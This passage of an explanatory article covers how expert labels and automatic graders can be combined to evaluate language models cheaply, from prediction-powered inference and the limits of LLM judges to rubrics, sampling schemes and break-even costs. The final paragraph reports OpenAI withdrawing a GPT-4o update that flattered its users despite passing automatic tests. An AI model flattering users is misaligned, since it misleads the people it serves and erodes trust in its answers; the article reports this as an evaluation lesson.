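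The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased. Because the evaluator picked the labelled outputs at random, F̄ₗ and F̄ᵣ have the same expected value, so the term in brackets is zero on average. If the grader added three points to every output, both averages would rise by three and the estimate would not change. A grader that measures something irrelevant would only add noise, and a λ near zero would remove most of it.

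If the physician labels only the replies that look interesting, the two automatic averages may differ for reasons that the formula can't correct. The formula also requires λ to be fixed in advance. Estimating it from the same labels, as most people do in practice, introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The method corrects the grader only towards the physician's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

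### The squared-correlation rule

When there are many unlabelled outputs, F̄ᵣ is almost free of sampling error. The remaining uncertainty comes from the average of Y − λF over the n labelled outputs, where Y is the expert label and F the automatic score. Its variance is Var(Y − λF)/n. Setting λ to the slope, Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), removes the part of Y that a straight line can predict from F:

Var(Y − λF) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)

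Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between automatic scores and expert labels. Without the grader, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. So n labels with the correction are worth n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it, and the fraction of labels saved is ρ²:

| Correlation | Labels saved | Labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

With n labelled and N unlabelled outputs, the exact saving is ρ²N/(n + N). An evaluator with 100 of each gets half the saving shown in the table.

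The correlation in this rule is calculated across individual responses. It is usually far lower than the model-level correlations that researchers quote for benchmarks, such as the 0.851 for voice assistants, which can't be used in the table. A benchmark with its own questions doesn't score the replies that experts labelled, so the labels can't be used to correct its scores.

Noise in the labels also limits how many of them automatic scores can save. The square of the noise ceiling is the reliability of the labels. In the data described earlier, one person's creativity rating of a drawing had a reliability of 0.39, so even a perfect predictor of creativity would save at most 39% of such ratings.

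### What translation metrics save

Translation again has the best data. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated the saving in human annotation on six datasets from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024. They wanted to measure the difference in quality between two translation systems, so Y was the difference between the human scores of two translations of the same text, and F was the difference between a metric's scores. They squared the correlation between Y and F for each pair of systems and averaged the results.

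These are the metrics that saved the most in the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, with BLEU, the old word-matching score, for comparison:

| Dataset | Best metric's correlation across systems | Labels it saves | Labels BLEU saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | 0.939 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian 2022 | 0.953 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English 2022 | 0.942 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese 2023 | 0.992 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
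| Japanese–English 2023 | 0.987 | 10.1% | 1.6% |

A metric that ranks whole systems almost perfectly may therefore save only a tenth of the human work. These metrics are also the best of 30 or more per dataset, chosen after the results were known, so someone choosing a metric in advance would probably save a little less.

Choosing a metric by its correlation across systems would have been a mistake. For Chinese–English, the metric with the highest correlation (0.984) saved 6.4% of the labels, while COMET-22, with a correlation of 0.942, saved 9.3%.

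The savings are small partly because differences between translations are hard to predict. In the Chinese–English data, the average metric had a correlation of about 0.34 with the human scores of single translations but only 0.17 with the difference between the scores of two translations. A difficult text tends to lower every system's human score, so a metric that also gives lower scores on difficult texts correlates better with the human scores. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this shared effect.

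Even so, Gao and colleagues recommend having people score both systems on the same texts. In the three 2022 datasets, using different texts for each system more than doubled the variance of the human-only comparison. Using the same texts therefore saved over half of the labels, several times what the best metric saved, at no extra expense. In the two 2023 datasets, using different texts raised the variance by only 16% and 18%.

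The correction also makes the confidence intervals more reliable. When the researchers used only scores from GEMBA, a language-model grader, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

Very small samples require a different test. In simulations with two equally good systems and 20 labels, the standard test produced a false winner up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The researchers' alternative, which randomly flips the signs of the observed differences to see what chance alone would produce, kept the rate near 5%.

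### When the model is as good as its grader

A grader that correlates better with experts would save more expert labels, but there may not be one for the strongest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

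Dorner and colleagues consider the case where every output is either right or wrong, and the grader approves or rejects it. The model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are right, and the grader's agreement is the share of its verdicts that match the truth. Their theorem assumes that the agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy. It also assumes that the evaluator labels a random sample and knows nothing else about the grader's errors. Under those conditions, they show that no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ, so the saving can't exceed ρ². They also show that ρ² is at most one half, which limits the saving to half of the expert labels.

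The second step holds because the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model. The grader's mistakes are the right answers it rejects and the wrong answers it approves. The model's mistakes are all the wrong answers, whether the grader rejects or approves them. Both totals include the wrong answers the grader approves, so the grader must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. A rejected answer therefore has at most a one-half chance of being wrong.

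For two yes-or-no variables, the squared correlation is a product of two differences:

ρ² = [P(wrong | rejected) − P(wrong | approved)] × [P(rejected | wrong) − P(rejected | right)]

If the grader is at all useful, both differences are positive. The first is at most one half and the second at most one, so ρ² is at most one half. Requiring 50% agreement excludes graders that are wrong so often that the evaluator could benefit from reversing their verdicts.

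Most graders do worse than the limit. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and three graders each give the correct verdict on 900:

| The grader's 100 mistakes | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers and approves no wrong ones | 44% |
| It rejects 50 right answers and approves 50 wrong ones | 20% |
| It approves everything, including 100 wrong answers | 0% |

An agreement rate of 90% therefore tells an evaluator very little about how many labels the grader will save.

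The limit matters most for the strongest models because they make few mistakes, and an older model makes at least as many when grading them. When a new model is the best available, no better model can grade it.

Using the grader without correction can rank models wrongly, which is much worse than saving no expert labels. If the grader's answers serve as the key for a yes-or-no test, and every model tested is right wherever the grader is right, then the models differ only on the questions the grader got wrong. A better model gets more of these right, but each right answer counts as a mistake because it differs from the key, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for the ten leading models on the MMLU exam, the ranking was badly scrambled.

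They also measured how many labels correction could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. The saving was less than half in every case except one, when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved.

The limit can be exceeded when its assumptions don't hold. For example, a grader can output a probability, which carries more information than a verdict. On MMLU this increased the savings, and Llama 3.1 405B could save slightly more than half of the labels for Llama 3 70B, which is five percentage points less accurate. It still saved less than half for the stronger Claude 3.5. The limit also rises if the grader makes only a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes. The grader can then multiply the effective number of labels by up to 2/ε instead of 2, or up to eight if it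 makes a quarter of the mistakes.

An evaluator may also know something about the grader's errors beforehand. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's rates of true and false approvals into the estimate itself. If a grader approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it approves 82% of a model's answers, then the share that are right is

(0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80

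An evaluator who knew those rates for the new model would need no new labels. But evaluators usually estimate the rates from older models' answers. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive and the grader approves 40% of them, the true share is 76%. Only labels on the new model's answers would reveal the difference.

### Rubrics written by experts

Dorner and colleagues note that their limit doesn't hold when grading is much easier than the task itself. Experts can make grading easier by writing down what a good answer must contain. A language model that couldn't diagnose a patient may still be able to check whether a reply mentions the right diagnosis.

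*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known example. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a model's reply meets. The reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest possible total.

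A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 8 for suggesting an antacid. A reply that only recommends an ambulance and an antacid would get 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

As with a benchmark, the experts do their work only once, but the models write free answers as they would for a patient.

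The grader still has to apply the criteria correctly. OpenAI tested this on 34 general criteria that several physicians had also applied to the same replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did in five of seven themes. This is good evidence that it applies those criteria correctly, but nearly all of the other 48,000 or so apply to only one conversation each and were not tested this way. Many are probably easier to apply because they name a specific fact.

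Like the translation rules described earlier, a rubric can't penalize a mistake that its author didn't foresee. An evaluator who needs to know what physicians think of a new model should therefore still have them grade a random sample of its replies from scratch. The evaluator can then use prediction-powered inference, with the rubric score as F and the physicians' overall grades as Y. A good rubric should raise the correlation between F and Y, so the evaluator has to buy fewer grades.

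### Choosing which outputs to label

So far the experts have labelled a purely random sample, but automatic scores can also help choose the sample. In stratified sampling, an evaluator might sort 1,000 replies by automatic score, divide them into ten groups of 100, and have experts label five replies from each group. The average of the 50 labels then can't be far off merely because the sample contained too many good replies.

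In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the gain from this kind of sampling with the gain from correction. They used existing human judgements from three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and human judgements of answers from 19 systems that cite evidence. Since people had already judged every item, they could hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the full human average.

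With ten groups and labels for a quarter of the items, even the best correction of the type tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Sampling and correction mostly use the same information. Replies within a group have similar automatic scores, so those scores can explain little of the variation in the experts' labels within that group. With fewer, broader groups, correction helped more.

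An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit of the formula with λ by grouping the outputs, labelling the same share of each group and averaging the labels. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate a weight, and the final number uses only human judgements. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with this method.

More elaborate schemes have experts label more outputs from the groups where they are likely to disagree with one another or with the grader. These schemes sometimes saved many more labels, but they could also make the estimate worse. Suppose the grader gives 400 replies nearly perfect scores, so the evaluator has experts check only four of them. If one in five of the 400 contains a serious error, there is about a 41% chance that none of the four will contain one.

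An evaluator can try to avoid this by labelling a small pilot sample to see which groups vary most. A cautious version of this approach reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, compared with using automatic scores alone to decide how many labels to collect from each group. But it helped in only one of eight tests on the preference data. When the researchers reused the pilot labels in the estimate, the nominal 95% confidence intervals on the question-answering data were too narrow and contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

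The choice of comparison can also make a scheme look better than it is. One published method of active sampling beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple grouped average for only four. Liu and colleagues also found that more accurate estimates for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one, because picking the best depends on the errors in the estimated differences between systems.

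### Labels that arrive out of order

Arena and similar sites also choose pairs of models non-randomly, showing some more often because, for instance, the two models are close in the ranking or one is new. The choice depends on earlier votes, which violates the assumption behind the standard correction.

Arena's rankings could be more precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematics ranking from October 2026, in which the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model.

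Their method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models. If the site shows one pair with a probability of 20% and another with 2%, a vote on the second counts ten times as much. Without the weights, the ranking could depend on which pairs the site showed more often, even after millions of votes. PP-Rank then adds a language model's predictions of how people would vote and uses the real votes to correct them, with a separate λ for each pair.

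In synthetic experiments, this cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. Savings in practice could be much smaller, since they depend on how well the grader predicts real voters. Sargent and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect grader, the site must keep giving every pair some chance of being shown. If it stops collecting votes on a pair, it can no longer detect that the grader is wrong about that pair.

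### Letting the grader replace people

Some evaluators would rather stop paying for labels altogether once an automatic grader is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a way to decide whether it is. Their test requires at least three people to label the same sample of outputs.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose three physicians have graded 100 replies. For each reply, the evaluator checks whether the automatic grader's score or the first physician's score is closer to the other two physicians' scores. If they are equally close, both get credit. Say the first physician gets credit on 80 replies and the automatic grader on 70.

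The test allows the grader to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for comparisons with experts and 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers. The grader's 0.70 therefore has to exceed 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 by more than chance would explain. The evaluator repeats the comparison for the other two physicians, and the grader passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the physicians.

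This is more informative than an agreement rate because it compares the grader with a person's performance on the same material. The test is still fairly easy to pass, since the margin for experts is generous and the grader is compared with single physicians rather than a panel.

A grader that passes can also make errors that don't cancel out. If it favors long replies, it will do so thousands of times, which can put models in the wrong order. A physician with the same preference affects only the replies that physician grades, and an evaluator can spread the work over many physicians. An evaluator who can afford some labels is therefore safer using them to correct the grader than using them once to justify replacing people.

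### A new model without human labels

All the corrections above need expert labels on outputs from the model being evaluated, because a grader's bias can differ between models. This problem is worse for a formula that predicts ratings from benchmark scores. On IMO-Bench, for example, such a formula would have missed how much better o3's proofs were than DeepSeek R1's, because the two models' short-answer scores were almost the same. Adding thousands of short-answer questions would make those scores more precise but would not improve the prediction.

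Calibrating on more of the older models wouldn't solve this either. It would show how far a typical model's rating lies from the prediction, but someone would still have to judge the new model's work to learn whether that model's rating is above or below its prediction.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, try to get closer by having automatic graders do the judging. Their method, ANCHOR, compares a new model's replies with those of older models that people have already ranked. It first learns from the older models how each grader's preferences differ from people's. The probability that a grader prefers the new model to older model j is

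1 / (1 + e^(−[c(θ − θⱼ) + h]))

Here θ and θⱼ are the two models' strengths as judged by people, as in Arena's Bradley–Terry model. c measures how strongly the grader responds to a difference that people would notice, and h is its bias towards visible features such as length and formatting. Once we know c, h and the older models' strengths, we can work out θ from the grader's verdicts.

For example, suppose a grader with c = 0.8 picks the new model's replies 60% of the time. If the grader is unbiased, people should prefer those replies about 62% of the time. If the new model's replies are longer and the grader's length bias adds 0.2 to the total in the square brackets, the figure for people drops to 56%.

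On Chatbot Arena data, ANCHOR estimated the strengths and ranks of new models more accurately than the other methods Zhou and colleagues tested. It uses the replies that people would read, which a benchmark formula does not.

But the method assumes that c and h are the same for the new model as for the older ones, and that the measured features account for all of the grader's bias. Suppose the grader in the example favors the new model's replies because of their tone, which nobody measured, and length plays no part. The method would then attribute the extra 0.2 to quality and give an estimate of 62% instead of 56%. Data from the older models also can't show how a grader scores a kind of reply that none of them wrote. More automatic comparisons would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, but human votes on the new model's replies could reveal the error.

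## When prediction pays for itself

A formula that predicts ratings from benchmark scores needs no expert labels on a new model, which is its main advantage over a corrected grader. But someone first has to pay experts to evaluate the calibration set, and the formula will sometimes be wrong. Whether the savings justify the initial expense and the errors depends mostly on how many models the formula is used on before it goes out of date.

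### The break-even condition

The calculation below is an illustration with assumed amounts. A developer can have experts evaluate every new model, or can fit a formula that predicts expert evaluations from benchmarks and have experts evaluate only some models.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of one expert evaluation of a model | $100,000 or $300,000 |
| k | Models that experts evaluate only to fit the formula | 10 |
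| N | Models the formula predicts before it needs refitting | 20 |
| f | Share of those N models that still go to experts | 0.2 |
| b | Benchmark cost per model | $5,000 |
| E | Expected loss per model from wrong predictions | $20,000 |

A 10% chance of a mistake that costs $200,000 would give the value of E in the table. Experts make mistakes too, so E should include only the extra loss from relying on the formula instead of on experts.

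Sending all N models to experts costs NC. With the formula, the developer pays kC for the calibration set, NfC for the models that still go to experts, and N(b + E) for benchmarks and mistakes. Dividing everything by C shows that prediction is cheaper if

N(1 − f) > k + N(b + E)/C

The left side is the number of expert evaluations avoided. The right side is the cost of avoiding them, also counted in expert evaluations.

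| C | N | Evaluations avoided | Cost of avoiding them | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20 | 16 | 15 | $100,000 (5%) |
| $300,000 | 20 | 16 | 11.7 | $1.3 million (22%) |
| $300,000 | 10 | 8 | 10.8 | −$850,000 |

Prediction barely pays for itself when it saves $100,000. The condition for breaking even leaves out the $50,000 cost of running the benchmark on the ten calibration models, which would halve that saving.

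A higher C shrinks only the last term of the condition. It doesn't change k or N, because the same expensive experts have to evaluate the calibration set. However high C is, the saving cannot exceed 1 − f − k/N of the original bill, or 30% in this example. If N were 12 or less, prediction would not save money at any value of C. The rising cost of experts is therefore a weaker argument for prediction than it seems, especially if N falls because the relation between benchmarks and ratings drifts faster among stronger models.

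### Changing the assumptions

If experts have already evaluated the ten models for another purpose, k is zero, N drops out of the condition, and prediction saves money whenever C(1 − f) is greater than b + E. In the example, it saves money when an expert evaluation costs more than $31,250. A company with an archive of expert ratings is in this position, provided the old ratings measure what it cares about now.

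The four models that experts still rate in each round can also join the next calibration set. If they replace four of the ten, k falls to six, and at $100,000 the comparison becomes 16 against 11. Replacing a saturated benchmark is cheaper still, because the developer would pay about $50,000 to run the new benchmark on the ten rated models instead of $1 million to have experts rate ten more. Gan and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings only for a substantially new kind of model.

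E may grow as models become more capable, because people use stronger models for more important work and benchmarks distinguish those models less well. If C triples to $300,000 and E triples to $60,000, prediction still pays, by 16 to 14.3. But if mistakes become twice as likely as well as three times as costly, E rises to $120,000 and prediction no longer pays, by 16 to 18.3. With C at $300,000, the break-even value of E is $85,000. A developer who doesn't know whether a mistake would cost $200,000 or $2 million can't tell whether prediction pays.

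### When people are cheap

We can fill in the condition with real prices from the voice-assistant study, although its raters were members of the public. Gan and colleagues paid each participant between $2.75 and $4, and about 111 people rated each model, so C was roughly $305 to $443 in payments. Running the full benchmark cost about $176 per model at an assumed $0.50 per GPU hour, around half as much as paying the raters.

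Using the selected 100 items would reduce b to about a dollar, leaving E as the main cost. If C is $400, f is 0.2, and the seven rated models are already paid for, prediction saves money only if E is below about $320. The regression put about 12% of held-out pairs in the wrong order. If a company choosing between a new model and a rival faced the same error rate, prediction would save money only if a wrong choice cost less than about $2,700.

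Few companies choosing a voice assistant have so little at stake, so most would do better to pay for the conversations unless they need an answer the same day. The payments don't include recruitment fees or the researchers' time, but those would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion for a company with a big product.

### Splitting the budget for one model

Published work on cost-optimal evaluation mostly addresses a different choice, which is how many of one model's outputs experts should label when an automatic grader can score them all. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for a random sample:

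p = √[(g/h) × M/(V − M)]

Here g is the price of an automatic score and h is the price of an expert label. V is the variance of the expert labels, and M is the average squared difference between the automatic scores and those labels.

Suppose an expert label costs $100, an automatic score costs $1, and M is half of V. Experts should label 10% of the outputs, and the evaluation costs about 40% less than an expert-only evaluation of equal precision. If the automatic scores were free, the saving would be 50%. If each one costs $10, perhaps because the grader reasons at length or uses tools, experts should label 32% of the outputs, and the saving drops to 13%. The squared-correlation rule leaves out the grader's price, so it overstates the savings from expensive graders.

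If M is at least h/(g + h) of V (99% at the lower grader price), the best share is 100% and the grader is useless. A grader whose scores are all three points too high could reach this threshold even if it ranks outputs perfectly. Rescaling its scores first, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did, avoids this.

They also derive a policy that sends an output to the expensive judge more often when the cheap grader is likely to be wrong about it. They tested the policy by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, using settings learned from comparisons of other models. It reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive judge was a majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap grader was a smaller Google model trained to predict those verdicts. A physician's verdicts would probably be harder to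 predict. On question-answering data with human labels, the method still helped, but choosing which answers to label was only slightly better than picking them at random.

This calculation has no k, because labels on each model's own outputs correct the grader for that model, but it does have a start-up cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled all of the first 200 outputs when they had no settings from similar models. That would cost $20,000 at $100 a label, although those labels also count towards the final estimate.

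Some evaluators can choose among several graders with different prices and accuracies. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget among them. The method relies mainly on the cheap graders when the budget is small and adds better ones when it is larger.

### Reusing a calibration

Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) comes closest to weighing k against N. Their method uses one system's outputs to learn how to convert a grader's scores into estimates of the expensive labels, then applies that conversion to other systems. They tested it on five systems and almost 5,000 Arena prompts. With expensive labels on 5% of the outputs, it ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly and cut the cost by a factor of 14.

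One of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful, which made four of the ten pairs easy to order. The expensive labels also came from GPT-5, so the result doesn't show that a translation fitted to human experts' labels would carry over as well.

The audit is the most useful part of the method for an evaluator. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 expensive labels on each new system to check whether the translated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator refits the translation or declines to state how good the system is. The audit showed that the unhelpful system's translated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. At $100 a label, auditing one system would cost $5,000 to $20,000.

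A similar audit of a benchmark formula would leave little need for the formula's prediction. Suppose expert ratings of a model's individual replies have a standard deviation of one point. The average of 100 ratings then has a standard error of 0.1, enough to detect an error of 0.28 points in the prediction about 80% of the time. But that average is a better estimate of the model's rating than a formula with errors of that size. With a response-level grader, an evaluator can use the same 100 ratings to correct thousands of automatic scores of the same model's replies, so both the ratings and the scores contribute to the final estimate.

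### Choosing what experts look at

The break-even condition assumes that the developer would otherwise send all N models to experts. Hardly anyone would spend $100,000 on each of 20 training checkpoints, so a formula that rates checkpoints helps the developer make a better choice than they would without ratings, but it doesn't save them $2 million.

The value of that choice is easy to estimate if the proxy scores and the human-rated quality of the candidates are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. A candidate one standard deviation above average on the proxy is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in quality. The highest of ten proxy scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking that candidate gains

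1.54ρ

standard deviations of quality compared with picking at random. The gain is 1.31 at ρ = 0.85 and 0.77 at ρ = 0.5.

A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 is unreliable for choosing a single candidate, because the one with the highest proxy score has about a one-in-five chance of being worse than the average of the ten. But if experts evaluate the three candidates with the highest proxy scores and choose the best, the expected gain rises from 0.77 to about 1.3, compared with 1.54 if they evaluate all ten. The developer therefore gets about 85% of the possible improvement for 30% of the expert cost, assuming the experts measure quality without error. Even this weak proxy helps a lot, since the expected gain would be only 0.85 if the three candidates were picked at random.

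These figures should be calculated from the correlation among the candidates being compared. If the candidates' benchmark scores are only 30% as spread out as those behind a published correlation of 0.85, range restriction lowers the correlation to about 0.44, and the gain from using the proxy alone falls to 0.67 standard deviations.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar gap when a GPT-5 grader chose among four replies to the same prompt. The grader's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all replies to 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. This was because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts produced good or bad replies from every system.

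If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.27 would capture 27% of the gain that perfect selection offers over random choice. The grader captured only 21%, probably in part because of ties. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in two-thirds of pairs. Asking it to compare two replies directly raised the captured gain on a set of pairs from 21% to 61%. However, some very easy pairs inflated both figures, and the benefit was less consistent when there were four replies to choose from. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg doesn't establish that people assigned them.

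### Evaluation in stages

*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) chooses among versions of an automatic grader by screening them in three stages. All versions judge a ninth of the comparisons, the best third of the versions judge a third of the comparisons, and the best ninth judge all of them. Each stage requires the same number of judgments, and together they require a third as many as a full test of every version.

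The same schedule could save expert time. If a full evaluation takes 900 judgements, testing nine candidate models in stages would take 2,700 judgements instead of 8,100. The main risk is dropping a good model early. If each model gets 100 comparisons, one that truly beats a common rival 55% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of winning half or fewer.

A pilot can show whether the last stage is affordable. In an example from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), one model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which suggests that a reliable verdict would take about 731 comparisons. An evaluator who can afford only 500 should report that the test was too small, not that the models are equally good. The pilot is only a rough guide, because winning 56% of 50 comparisons is compatible with a true win rate from about 42% to 70%.

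Developers rarely publish how they combine automatic tests with human review. OpenAI described its process in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The automatic tests had looked good, and the small number of users given the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Paying experts for the last stage of testing is worthwhile only if their doubts can stop a model that has passed the cheaper stages.
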